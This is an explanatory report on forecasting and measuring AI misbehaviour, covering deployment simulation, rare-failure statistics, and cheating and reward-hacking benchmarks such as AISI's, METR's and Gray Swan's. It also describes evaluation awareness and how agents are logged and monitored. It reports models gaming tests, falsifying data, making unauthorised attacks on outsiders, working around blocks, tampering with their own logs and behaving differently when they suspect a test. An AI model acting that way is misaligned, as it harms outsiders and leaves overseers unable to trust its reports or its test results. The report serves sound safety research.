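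The team had registered a prediction that the simulation would win overall, but reports that the data did not support it. The registered test penalises a forecast more the lower the probability it gave to the actual count, so common misbehaviour carries more weight. The simulation's large gain on lying about tools almost exactly cancelled its loss on made-up facts, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining deficit. The result depends so heavily on these three of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour that it is better read as a draw than as a defeat for the simulation.

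The timing of the forecasts also weakens the evidence. The team registered its first forecasts in March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. In April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes, it replaced them with forecasts from an improved simulation. The published errors come from the revised forecasts. The March forecasts, the only ones OpenAI made before release, did not beat the old rates or the difficult-prompt tests by more than chance could explain.

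The forecasts also did not become steadily more accurate. For the nine kinds of disallowed content with published rates at every release, the simulation's median error was about 1.4 for GPT-5.1, 1.9 for GPT-5.2 and 1.5 for GPT-5.4. Reusing the old rates would have given median errors of about 1.8, 1.3 and 1.4, respectively.

The success of the simple method is some evidence that behaviour is predictable. Many rates barely changed from one model to the next, so a customer could have guessed them from the previous model's record. But the exceptions can be large. Extremist content rose from 0.1 to 2 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, and the rate of lying about tools tripled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Simulation is worth doing if it gives warning of such jumps, as it did for lying about tools.

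### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, which used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues found afterwards that their automated audit would have detected this fault before release. It was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour they knew of in ChatGPT over these releases, and it was fairly common. Detecting one easy fault in hindsight is weak evidence of how many subtler faults the audit would find.

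The forecast for GPT-5.4 then suggested that calculator hacking would almost disappear, but the rate tripled. To find out why, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, so that any difference from its real behaviour had to come from the simulation rather than from a change in what users asked. Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. With a perfect copy of the real setting, the worst error for any kind of behaviour would have been about 2.5 instead of 21.

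The team suspects the cause was a difference between the software that produced the replays and the software that runs ChatGPT, and has since fixed it. If that was the cause, later forecasts should be noticeably better. But of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, five were wrong by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error for a company deciding whether to release a model.

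Users also change what they ask, and OpenAI changes the instructions that ChatGPT receives. While a single model was in use, the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more from week to week than between one model and the next. A forecast that is accurate for one fortnight can therefore be wrong for another. Williams and colleagues think replaying only the most recent conversations would help.

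### Agents and simulated tools

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, each of which depends on files and services that have changed since the original job. Giving an unreleased model access to the real systems could also cause the damage the forecast is meant to warn about.

OpenAI's solution is to simulate the tools with another model. When the agent asks to run a program or open a web page, this model writes a plausible result. It can consult the record of the original job, a copy of the code from that time, and a database of past tool calls and results. It can also read from some live services but not change them. OpenAI tested this on about 120,000 jobs that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent.

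To test realism, the team asked a GPT-5.4 judge to tell a real continuation of a job from a simulated one. Simulations made without the extra information passed as real only 11.6% of the time, while those made with all of it did so 49.5% of the time, almost the 50% expected from random guessing. The team had tuned the simulator against this same judge, so another judge might spot the simulations more often. More reassuringly, GPT-5.4 misbehaved at similar rates in simulated and real work.

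These simulations sometimes predict worse behaviour from the newer model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave slightly more than GPT-5.4 in several respects when working for the company's own staff. Some of the increase came from treating existing work as its own and from acting when the user had only asked a question. Nearly all of it was minor. On a severity scale from 0 to 4, the monitor rated 0.01% of cases at level 3 for both models and none at level 4.

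OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks and forecast that GPT-6 Astra would receive about 53% fewer flags at level 3 or above than GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor that raised the flags relied on the model's chain of thought. Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there, so the monitor may have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour. OpenAI also warns that its own staff's work is a poor guide to what customers will ask for.

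### Forecasts by outsiders

Outside researchers cannot see OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. The people in it got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their conversations. The team replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models.

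Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. If the actual rate is 10 per 100,000, a forecast that is too high by the average error would be about 24 per 100,000 with WildChat and about 18 with private data. The WildChat forecasts also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in 64% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. They are useful as a rough check but would not settle a close comparison between two companies' models.

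Outsiders usually can't read a model's full chain of thought either. When the graders couldn't see it, the average error for dishonesty and similar misbehaviour rose from 2.5 to 3.1, though this could be due to chance. WildChat contains only chats, so the result does not show that outsiders could forecast what agents will do. WildChat may also work better for OpenAI's models than for others, since its conversations came from ChatGPT users.

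### What an accurate forecast leaves open

A multiplicative error of 1 means that the forecast matched the rate the graders found after release, but both figures can be wrong. Suppose a model lies in 40 of every 100,000 replies, both in the simulation and in real use, and the graders catch half of the lies in each. The forecast and the measured rate will both be 20 per 100,000, so the error will be 1 even though the true rate is twice as high.

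When misbehaviour is rare, false alarms can badly distort a forecast. If the true rate is 2 cases per 100,000 replies, a grader that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 would add about 10 false cases. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-5.5 showed more made-up facts than for GPT-5.4, but the company thought that removing personal details from the conversations might have caused false alarms.

New kinds of misbehaviour are harder for a monitor to grade than familiar ones. To simulate a new kind, OpenAI removed the description of a known kind from its monitor's instructions and reran the monitor on past cases. The monitor rated 95% of the serious cases at severity 2 or higher, but fewer than half at 3 or higher. OpenAI's human reviewers mostly read cases rated 3 or higher, so they would have missed many of the serious ones.

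Old conversations also lack the requests that people will make only because the new model is better. Someone who never trusted the old model with a tax return may give the new one theirs, along with bank statements and passwords. Williams and colleagues accept that their results do not cover sudden changes in what a model can do. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were all chat models with similar uses, so they were fairly easy cases to forecast.

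The replay stops after one reply, but in real use the reply affects what happens next. A slightly flattering answer may lead a user to confide more, and the serious harm may come many messages later. The team found no meaningful improvement when it simulated several turns, which suggests that stopping after one reply matters little for typical chats. It could matter more for a long agent job, because the old agent did the earlier work and the replay cannot show what would have happened if the new agent had taken a different approach from the start.

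The comparison also leaves out much of ChatGPT's use: business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and conversations of users who have not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The same exclusions apply before and after release, so they do not make the forecasts look less accurate. But the forecasts do not cover temporary chats, which people may well use for things they want to hide.

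OpenAI chose the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, built the graders, ran the simulation and scored the results. It has been fairly open about the failures. For instance, its researchers corrected an error that had made their method look better than it was, and they published the calculator-hacking forecast. But nobody outside the company can repeat the main comparison, because it depends on private conversations.

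### When a sample contains no cases

Deployment simulation works only for misbehaviour common enough to appear in the sample. OpenAI says its experiments could not measure anything rarer than about one case in 200,000 messages. A disaster that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

The rule of three gives a limit on how common an event can be if a sample contains no cases of it. If each conversation has a probability p of going wrong, the chance that n independent conversations all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p that would make such a clean sample happen only 5% of the time:

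(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a million conversations contain no cases of a behaviour, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3 per million, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A service with a billion conversations a day could therefore have anywhere from zero to about 3,000 cases a day, and the sample is too small to narrow that range.

By the same rule, a developer would need 30 million conversations without a disaster to show with 95% confidence that disasters happen in fewer than one in ten million. Samples are much smaller for agents. If a simulation of 120,000 jobs produced no cases at the highest severity, the developer could conclude with the same confidence only that such cases occur in fewer than about one in 40,000 jobs.

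The upper limit is higher if the grader misses some cases. If it catches only half, finding none in n conversations gives a limit of about 6/n rather than 3/n. The rule also assumes that the conversations are independent and resemble future ones. A thousand conversations from one office may contain little more information than a few dozen from different users. A sample of old conversations cannot limit how often a behaviour will occur once people start using the model in a new way.

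### Extrapolating from near misses

Two models can both pass a thousand tests even if one comes much closer to failing than the other. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to forecast failures. The researchers, most of them from Anthropic, noted that a model that almost always refuses a dangerous request may still answer it once in 10,000 tries. They call the chance that the model answers the request's elicitation probability.

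Most requests have a tiny elicitation probability, and much of the danger comes from the few with the highest. The more requests people make, the more likely it is that one of them is unusually effective. Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probability tends to rise with the number of requests in a regular way:

−log p(n) ≈ C × n⁻ᵏ

Here about one request in n has an elicitation probability above p(n), and C and k are constants that depend on the model and the kind of request. To estimate the constants, the researchers rank the test requests by elicitation probability, take the top ten and fit a straight line to suitably transformed values. They then extend the line to forecast p(n) for a larger number of requests.

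Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, about one in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and the highest is 10⁻⁴. Going from 100 requests to 1,000 has then cut the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the pattern holds, the highest probability among 10,000 requests will be about 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or one in 460. Among 100,000 it will be about 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, which means somebody will find a wording that works about once in every 60 tries, even though the model may have refused every request in the test.

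The researchers tested this with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using another model to write 100,000 requests for each. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the combinations of sample sizes they tried, forecasts were that close 72% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the requests, underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the researchers' method, which used only the riskiest requests.

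If a forecast of one success in 1,000 tries is off by a factor of ten, the true figure could be one in 100 or one in 10,000. That may be precise enough for a developer to conclude that a safeguard will eventually fail, but it is much too rough for estimating how many people will be harmed. For most of these tests, the researchers also measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence because that takes little computation, though the same instructions can be worded in many other ways.

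They also forecast whether different instructions from developers would lead a model to choose options that gave it more power or kept it from being shut down. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by only 5 percentage points on average. But the average error was 14 points when no instruction in the test had pushed that probability above 50%, which is when a forecast is most useful. The model was answering multiple-choice questions, and its answers may not match what it would do as an agent.

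Jones and colleagues never compared their forecasts with real use. They checked them against larger samples of the same kind of request, at most about a thousand times the size of the small ones. Forecasting a billion requests from 1,000 tests means extrapolating to a million times the sample size. Real attackers also learn from their failures and from one another, so their requests may improve faster than a random sample would suggest.

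*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) explains how this kind of extrapolation can mislead. The paper studies pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k tries, which applies to attacks as well as to useful work. Researchers often fit a straight line to its logarithm and extend it. But the points they fit come from the same small sample, so their errors tend to be correlated, and a trend that dominates over the first hundred tries may fade over the next million. Kazdan and colleagues got better forecasts by estimating how the chance of success varies from prompt to prompt and using more of their tries on the hardest prompts.

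### Making rare failures easier to find

Another approach is to make failures more common on purpose and then correct for the increase. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, altered the internal activity of small open models to make them give harmful replies more often. They then weighted each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

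Suppose the altered model gives 100 harmful replies in 500 tries, and each is 2,000 times as likely from the altered model as from the original. Each harmful reply then counts as 1/2,000 of a case, so the estimate for the original model is (100/2,000)/500, or one in 10,000. Finding one such reply from the original model would take about 10,000 tries on average. Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

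Their results also show that testing each request once can miss many requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. When the researchers took Llama 3.1 8B's most likely reply to each of 313 dangerous requests, only 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. When they sampled 10,000 replies per request, 74% got at least one. Innocent changes of wording could also raise or lower the chance of a harmful reply by several powers of ten, so a precise estimate for one wording may be badly wrong for another.

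This method requires access to the inside of the model. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes one that needs only the replies, so it could be used to test GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It looks for prompts that make a model produce extremely long replies, which waste money. A program finds the prompts with the longest replies, generates variations on them, keeps the variations with the longest replies and repeats. If each of three rounds keeps the top tenth, the remaining prompts represent about one in 1,000 of the original range (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). As few as 200 replies were enough for an estimate.

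However, a mathematical procedure generates these prompts as strings of tokens, so they do not represent requests from real people. Eshra and colleagues therefore warn that their figures allow comparisons between models under the same conditions but do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in use. Deployment simulation uses realistic prompts, but too few to find rare failures. Williams and colleagues suggest combining the two ideas by replaying more of the conversations that seem likely to go wrong and correcting for the skewed sample. This would work only if the old conversations included the kind of situation in which the new model fails.

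## Whether newer models misbehave less, and whether tests can show it

Testers can find out whether misbehaviour is declining from one generation to the next only by giving successive models the same tasks under the same rules. A forecast for a single model does not show this. Few published tests compare models this way, and their results conflict.

### Five models on the same cybersecurity tasks

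In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported how often models cheat in its cybersecurity tests. The model has to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated computer system, and the rules limit what it may attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut that the rules forbid or that lies outside the task. For example, some models searched online for the solution or probed the scoring software for the answer, though nobody had prompted them to cheat.

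AISI ran each of five models 475 times, and another AI model read the record of each run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it*. All five models sometimes cheated. The rates below come from The Decoder, and the ranges are based on the number of runs.

| Model | Runs with cheating | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 11.0–17.2% |
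| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 8.5–14.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 9.6–15.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 6.5–11.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 5.4–10.2% |

Each range is the measured rate plus or minus a margin of error:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the measured rate and n is the number of runs. For GPT-5.4, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.141 × 0.859 / 475), or 3.1 points. The margin for the difference between two models' rates is larger, because both rates are uncertain. For GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, it is √(3.1² + 2.9²), or 4.2 points. Their rates differ by only 2.7 points, so the study cannot show that the newer model cheated less. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of that size, AISI would have needed about 2,400 runs of each model.

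The table lists OpenAI's three models in order of release, and their cheating rates show no trend. The evidence for a difference between companies is stronger. OpenAI's models cheated in 12.7% of runs and Anthropic's in 8.5%, a gap of about 4 points with a margin of error of 2.5. These margins treat every run as independent, and could be too narrow if many runs were attempts at the same task.

AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating, and concluded that how a company trains a model matters more. That is plausible, but five models are too few to rule out a moderate link, because with so few the correlation would have to be about 0.88 or higher to be distinguishable from chance.

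The monitoring model can also miss cheating, so AISI treats the rates as lower limits. It may have missed more in GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, because AISI did not have full access to their reasoning. In that case, GPT-5.6 Sol may have been an improvement on them after all. Asking the models would not have settled the question, because when AISI asked them about runs in which they had cheated, they described their actions as wrong less than half the time.

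### How cheating upset a capability estimate

GPT-5.6 Sol did not stand out in AISI's study. But in June, METR (2026) tested the model on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR notes that prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, which may be why the two results differ.

METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is the time a human expert would need. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a set of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the group fits a curve to each model's results and finds the task length at which the curve crosses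 50%.

METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model cheats, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% range of 5 to 40 hours. Counting those runs as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400 hours, because no data remained for several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a strong model.

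The estimate is so sensitive because METR has few long tasks. If a model succeeds at most of them, the curve is still above 50% at the longest task, and METR has to extend it far beyond that point. None of the three ways of treating cheating is clearly right. Counting a cheating run as a failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to do the task honestly, but counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. METR does not regard any of the figures as robust. Misbehaviour can therefore make a model's abilities harder to predict, as well as its behaviour.

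### Wide gaps between companies

The AI security company Gray Swan (2026) launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December. One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a weakness in how its work is scored instead of doing the task. Gray Swan funds its public tests itself, though it also tests models privately for AI developers.

According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, rates of reward hacking across 25 scenarios ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 50.9%. These are all recent models, so the spread shows differences between products on sale at the same time, not a change between generations. How often AI misbehaves in practice therefore depends partly on which models people choose.

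Gray Swan must have run at least some of its 25 scenarios several times, because one run of each could not produce a rate as low as 0.8%. But repeating a scenario does not make the test more varied. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, so a single scenario could account for the whole gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Claude models. The gap between those Claude models and Gemini 3.8 Flash is equivalent to about 15 scenarios, which is much too large for one scenario to explain.

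Another test gives a similar order but very different rates. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports results from CheatBench, a benchmark by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated least, at 11%, followed by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%. Gemini and DeepSeek models reached 75% and Grok 78%. If CheatBench included an OpenAI model, that model must have scored at least 39%, since only Claude scored lower than Muse Spark. Gray Swan, by contrast, puts GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol below 10%. Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's creators, told IT Brew that a plain instruction like "Do your own work" can sometimes keep cheating under control.

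Joining results from different tests into a trend would be a mistake. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a rate of 0% on the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Claude Opus 4.7 had 9.1% in AISI's study, and Claude Opus 5.5 had either 4.1% or 11%, depending on the test. Someone could use these figures to argue that Claude models got worse and then better, or that they kept getting worse. Even within one test, the rate depends on the detection method. The US standards agency NIST warns that its cheating figures show what its current tool detected and are not an absolute claim about any model.

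### Conflicting results for GPT-6 Astra

The comparison between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra is more informative because several groups gave both models the same tests. OpenAI's tests included the simulation of its staff's coding work described in the previous section. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave both models a simulated research task. AISI published its results in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026).

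| What the test counted | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-severity flags in simulated coding work | OpenAI | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Unwanted outcomes in simulated office work, under the default policy | OpenAI | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Working around a warning or a block | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Attacking a planted shortcut in very hard cyber tasks | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Falsifying data in a simulated research task | Apollo Research | 36% | 0.17% |
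| Unauthorised attacks on outsiders in simulated cyber tests | Souly and colleagues | 6.3% | 29.2% |

OpenAI based its coding result on 34 higher-severity flags for Astra and 73 for Sol in 54,218 simulated tasks. These flags cover acts that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Because the counts are small, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%, but chance is very unlikely to explain all of it. Milder flags also fell, from 19.5% of tasks to 13.6%. However, Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol did.

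AISI started each model partway through a difficult cybersecurity task in which every attempt so far had failed. Another AI model simulated everything the tested model saw, including internet access that appeared to be on by accident, so no outsider was at risk. The team wrote 100 scenarios, set aside the ten in which Astra had misbehaved most often in early tests, and ran the other 90 five times each to see how the models behaved more generally.

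The table shows the share of runs in which a model tried to tamper with outside software to reach its goal. GPT-5.5, which Souly and colleagues tested on fewer scenarios, never attempted this. The exact figures come from Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). With about 450 runs per model, the margins of error are roughly 4 points for Astra and 2 for Sol, so the difference between them is not due to chance. AISI had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI normally uses to block such activity.

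The instructions listed the networks that the model could attack but did not mention the internet. In the ten scenarios it had set aside, the team added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. With that sentence added, the number of runs with the most serious misconduct fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49 (about 8%, with a 95% range of roughly 2% to 20%). The headline's phrase "despite being told not to" fits those four runs best, though Souly and colleagues consider the other attacks clear violations too.

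Unclear wording can also matter outside simulations. AISI built the test after real incidents, including one in July in which its own test agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. OpenAI reports that AISI sees the lack of instructions on how to use the internet as a possible cause.

The rate does not reflect how often Astra asked the user for permission. In the ten worst scenarios, it asked at least once in 82% of runs, while Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. The only reply it could get was an automatic message telling it to use its best judgement, which it treated as approval in 44% of runs. An attentive user could have refused, so AISI's result is a better guide to agents that run unattended than to agents whose users answer questions.

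### Why both results can be true

OpenAI's coding simulation uses ordinary work, in which serious misbehaviour is rare, while AISI chose situations that were likely to tempt a model. Which model misbehaves less overall depends on how often such situations arise. Suppose that a share s of an organisation's jobs resemble AISI's scenarios and the rest resemble the coding work of OpenAI's staff. If every incident counts equally, Astra has the lower overall rate when:

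0.063% × (1 − s) + 29.2% × s < 0.135% × (1 − s) + 6.3% × s

This is true if s is below about 0.3%, or one job in 320. Most offices would be well below that, but a company that uses agents to test computer security could be well above it. Weighting incidents by harm would lower the break-even point, because a deliberate attack on an outsider is usually worse than a coding agent exceeding its permissions. Misbehaviour would therefore rise for some users and fall for others, even if they all switched from the same old model to the same new one.

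The mix of tasks does not fully explain the results, however. OpenAI also tested the models on extremely hard cyber tasks, planting a shortcut near each one without telling the models to leave it alone. Sol attacked the shortcut in more than half of the runs and Astra never did, which is the reverse of AISI's result.

Training might explain this. OpenAI penalises cheating and unauthorised actions in training, although it did not build training tasks to match this test. Astra may have learned not to attack the systems around a test, but not learned to leave outsiders alone. Alternatively, Astra may have suspected that OpenAI's test was a trap, which would make it more careful, and that AISI's was a harmless simulation, which might make it less careful. Neither organisation has shown which explanation is correct.

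The improvement did not continue with OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the company's finding that it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, and it showed more signs of detecting that it was being tested. Yet it has the lowest rate of reward hacking in the press reports of Gray Swan's results.

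Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI's newer models behave worse, because he expects tests to become more misleading over time. His conclusion would follow if models behave better when they recognise a test and are getting better at recognising tests. If recognising a test sometimes makes a model behave worse, newer models could have improved even though their scores are similar.

### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

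Researchers usually measure evaluation awareness by having an AI model read the tested model's chain of thought and count the runs in which the tested model writes that it may be in a test. By this measure, awareness is common in OpenAI's recent models. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research found such remarks in 41.1% of Astra's runs and 27.7% of GPT-5.5's runs at a very high reasoning setting, and in 50.6% of Astra's runs at the maximum setting.

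How often models show awareness depends heavily on the test. In OpenAI's simulated coding work, Astra showed awareness in 9.6% of runs and Sol in 2.8%. The rate in the original jobs was 0.76%, but several models had done them, so that figure is not a fair baseline for Astra.

OpenAI also measures a broader behavior it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. The term comes from tabletop games, where a player metagames by using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. A coding agent that writes "the grader will probably check only the last file" is metagaming, even if it doesn't recognize the task as a safety test. If it then neglects the other files, OpenAI calls this oversight gaming, because acting on the thought undermines what the test was meant to measure. An agent that notes it may be in a test but then works as usual has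 shown awareness without engaging in oversight gaming.

All of these measures miss a model that recognises a test but doesn't say so in writing. They can also miss written remarks. Souly and colleagues found that their tools sometimes overlooked Astra's comments when run on a whole transcript at once, so they began checking each message separately.

A remark about being tested does not prove that the model knows it is in a test, either. Astra once miscounted a file's 64-character fingerprint as 63 characters and decided that it was fake. It also called the same target real at one point in a run and simulated at another. Souly and colleagues suggest that Astra may sometimes have used the idea of a simulation as an excuse for an attack it would have made anyway.

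### How awareness distorts a measured rate

If a model recognises a test in a share a of its runs, the measured rate of misbehaviour is:

measured rate = a × (rate when aware) + (1 − a) × (rate when unaware)

In real use, a model seldom has reason to suspect a test, so what matters most is how often it misbehaves when it doesn't suspect one. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of runs when it is unaware of being tested and 2% when it is aware. If it recognises a tenth of the tests, the measured rate is 9.2%. If its successor has the same two rates but recognises half of the tests, the measured rate falls to 6%. The new model would appear to misbehave about a third less often, though customers would see no change.

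Greater awareness can also raise the measured rate of misbehavior. If a model misbehaves in 20% of runs when it thinks its surroundings are simulated and in 10% otherwise, the same rise in awareness would increase the measured rate from 11% to 15%. Souly and colleagues think something like this may explain part of the increase from Sol to Astra, because Astra wrote more often that its surroundings were simulated.

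Researchers can partly correct for awareness by excluding runs in which a model mentions it. When OpenAI excluded every coding task in which either Sol or Astra mentioned it, Astra had about 57% fewer higher-severity flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer across all tasks. Stated awareness therefore does not explain Astra's improvement in that simulation.

Silent awareness is harder to account for. In Apollo's research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. If it had mentioned a test in half of the runs and all 17 cases came from the other half, its rate when unaware would still be only 0.34%. But if it had silently recognised the test in all but 100 runs and behaved well whenever it did, its rate when unaware would be 17%. Nothing suggests that silent recognition was that common, but counting written remarks cannot rule it out. Apollo considers Astra's low rates of misbehaviour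 weak evidence in either direction, because Astra showed high awareness of being tested and Apollo had little time to test it.

METR raised a similar worry in June, before Astra's release. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious faults somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had detected them and disclosed them to METR, and so would probably have detected worse ones. METR wrote that it might be more concerned if a later model had far fewer visible faults, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

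Treating every improvement as a bad sign would be unreasonable, though. An improvement is more convincing if it also appears in tests the model does not recognise.

### How far realistic tests help

An obvious remedy is to make tests look like real work. Deployment simulation seems to do this for ordinary chats. Nexairi Mentis, a site that summarises research, reports that in April 2026 four models could not reliably tell AISI's staged research tasks from deployment. Newer models are also not always more aware of being tested. A preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned tests less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 had, though both models are about a year old.

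OpenAI's coding simulation comes fairly close to real work. When OpenAI repeated its realism check with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, Sol mistook Astra's simulated work for the real job 42.6% of the time, while random guessing would have produced that error 50% of the time. Rates of metagaming were almost identical in real and simulated work. However, Astra may notice details that Sol missed.

Dangerous situations are harder to simulate convincingly, since there are few real records to replay. To make their scenarios more realistic, Souly and colleagues gave the simulating model tools to calculate details such as file fingerprints correctly, and let it redo a response when the tested model spotted a mistake. Astra still found genuine errors.

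Astra misbehaved more often in the more realistic version of the test, though. It carried out such attacks in 29.2% of runs, compared with 60 of 499 runs (12%) in an earlier, less realistic version that OpenAI included in its report on Astra. AISI also changed other parts of the test, so greater realism may not have caused the increase, but the result does not support the idea that Astra misbehaved only because the simulation was crude.

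So far, researchers have made tests that are close to realistic mainly for everyday chats and coding, where serious misbehaviour is rare. They do not yet know how much a model's behaviour changes when it detects possible signs of a test in the situations that worry AISI most. Records of real use could help answer that if somebody keeps them and looks for the rare cases.

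## How widely deployed systems are logged and monitored

To find rare misbehaviour in real use, a company needs a record of what its AI systems did and some way to search it. By March 2026, OpenAI had both for nearly all the work its staff gave to coding agents. There is much less evidence about everyone else, and no one appears to have measured how coverage has changed.

### What a log contains

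Help Net Security's *Agent Beacon* (2026) describes a free program from the start-up Asymptote Labs that records the work of coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Depending on the agent, Beacon can collect the user's prompts, the agent's tool calls, the commands it runs, its file edits, and the user's decisions to approve or refuse an action. It puts records from different agents into a common format so one search can cover them all.

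The level of detail in a log determines what a reviewer can find out. If an agent deletes a folder, a full log would show the user's request, the command, its result and whether anyone approved it. A log with only times and tool names would show that the agent ran a command at 10:42, but not whether it removed an old draft or a customer database. Beacon keeps everything by default, but a company can leave out prompts, command output and the text of edits, or strip sensitive details first, so two companies that both log their agents may hold very different records.

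The log also has to be somewhere the agent can't change it. Chetan Arora, a computer scientist at Monash University, told The Indian Express that about one in five agents in the Hugging Face break-in tried to tamper with their own activity records. An agent may be able to change a log stored on the laptop where it works, so it is safer to copy each entry to a separate system immediately. Simon Willison, a technology blogger quoted by Inc. Russia, would rather rely on detailed records of network traffic than on AI monitors. These records show which outside computers a machine contacted, regardless of what the agent wrote about its intentions.

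Logging is easier to buy off the shelf than monitoring. Justin D'Souza, Asymptote's chief executive, told Help Net Security that there is still no standard way to write rules for detecting suspicious agent activity, which he attributes to the lack of a common log format. He sells a product meant to fill that gap, so he has an interest in saying so, but practitioners in the US government's workshops also complained about missing standards.

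### How a case reaches a human reviewer

Few companies could afford to have a powerful model, let alone a person, read everything their agents do, so monitoring usually works in stages. Apollo Research's Watcher, launched in February 2026, checks each action a coding agent proposes. According to Inc. Russia, a fast general filter passes suspicious actions to a more specialised check, which can block the action automatically or ask a person to confirm it.

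Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. A filter flags 10,000 actions, including 90 of the harmful ones. A stronger model checks those 10,000 and sends 200 to human reviewers, including 80 of the harmful ones. The reviewers read 200 cases instead of a million, but 20 harmful actions do not reach them. The filter missed ten of those 20, so replacing the stronger model with a better one would not help find those ten.

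The cost of such a system depends mainly on how much the first filter lets through:

average cost per action = cost of the filter + (share flagged × cost of the full check)

Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) report in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that Anthropic used this approach to cut the extra computation for its "constitutional classifiers", which check a model's replies for forbidden content, from 23% to about 1%. For example, if the full check adds 23% to the computation for a reply and the filter flags 2% of replies, the full checks add only 0.46% on average (0.02 × 23%), which leaves about half a percentage point for the filter itself. The reduction may be smaller for agents, because a check often has to take in many earlier steps to tell whether the latest one is harmful.

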